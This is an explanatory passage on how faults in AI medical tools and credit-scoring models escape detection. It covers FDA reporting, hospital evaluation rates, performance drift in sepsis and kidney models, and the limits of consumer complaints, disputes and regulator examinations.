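Medical device makers in the United States must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them, generally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths too, within ten working days. This works reasonably well when an infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose. But when a patient dies of sepsis after an alert fails to sound, the staff may never investigate whether the software contributed to the death.

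*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 adverse-event reports to 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The rest may have been very safe, but the reporting system records malfunctions better than wrong predictions. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Makers of software that device law does not cover have none of these reporting duties.

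Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had evaluated it for bias, or about 40% and 29% of all hospitals.

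The 2024 figures were better. The federal health IT office reported in 2025 that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI and that, of these, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% did some checking after introducing it. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and either a single test at installation or a monthly audit could count as an evaluation.

Hospitals need to test a model more than once because of **performance drift**, a change in how well it works when patients, treatments or record-keeping change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic Sepsis Model alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients so much. Across 24 American hospitals, the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

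Slow drift is easier to miss. Davis and colleagues (2017) examined nine years of predictions from models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk. Suppose a sepsis tool alerts nurses when predicted risk reaches 10%, because the hospital accepts nine needless checks to find one case. If better infection control cuts the true risk at that score to 6%, nurses will make almost 16 needless checks for each case. The unchanged threshold then implies a different value judgement from the one the hospital made.

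Such changes are hard to detect when the numbers are small. If an alert flags 100 patients a month and 13 normally have sepsis, the count will often vary between 10 and 16 by chance. A fall to eight in one month could easily be chance too. Over a year, a fall from 156 cases to 96 would be unmistakable, but by then nurses would have made 60 extra needless checks. For a minority group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the same evidence would take ten years to collect.

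A useful tool can also come to look inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. If they respond to a correct prediction of 20% risk and prevent half of the cases, only ten of every 100 flagged patients will become ill. A model retrained on those records will estimate the risk for such patients at 10% and may stop flagging the people it was helping. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned about this in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). Recording which patients received treatment because of an alert helps, but a clean comparison requires withholding alerts for some patients at random, which is hard to justify once doctors believe that the alerts save lives.

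### Why refused borrowers leave little trace

A bad lending decision is easier to document than a missed diagnosis, because US lenders generally keep consumers' applications for at least 25 months. But it is still mostly up to the borrower to notice the mistake. The CFPB received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, roughly 85% of them about credit or consumer reports. Complaints can expose faults that a borrower can recognise, such as a stranger's debt on their report, but not that a model gives everyone who recently moved house too low a score.

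Disputes have the same limit, since consumers can challenge entries they think are wrong but not the weight a lender gives to a correct entry. A credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a challenged item. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with help. About one in four found an error that might matter, and 13% saw their score change after disputing it.

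Examiners are best placed to find a fault that affects thousands of applicants, because they can inspect the model and compare many applicants. In January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examiners had found credit card lenders whose scoring models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants, and had told them to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders in such reports. That April, its chief legal officer announced that the bureau would halve its examinations, and its 2026 rule removed the legal basis for challenging unintended disparities under the credit act. Examiners therefore have fewer opportunities and less authority to look for such faults.

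Lawsuits can force a company to hand over its records, but somebody has to suspect a fault first. Outsiders have more evidence to go on in mortgage lending, because most US mortgage lenders must report data on their applications, including refusals and applicants' race and income, and the government publishes much of it. Card and car lenders have no similar duty. In the EU, developers of high-risk AI will have to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an unlawfully discriminatory credit model could count. The high-risk duties won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and developers will only be able to report incidents they notice.

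The lender can look for wrong refusals itself by approving some applicants it would normally refuse, which is fairly cheap for borderline cases. If the model is right, and with the profit and loss figures used earlier, such a loan loses an average of $700 when the default risk is 20%, but only $100 when it is 8%, just above the 6% cut-off.
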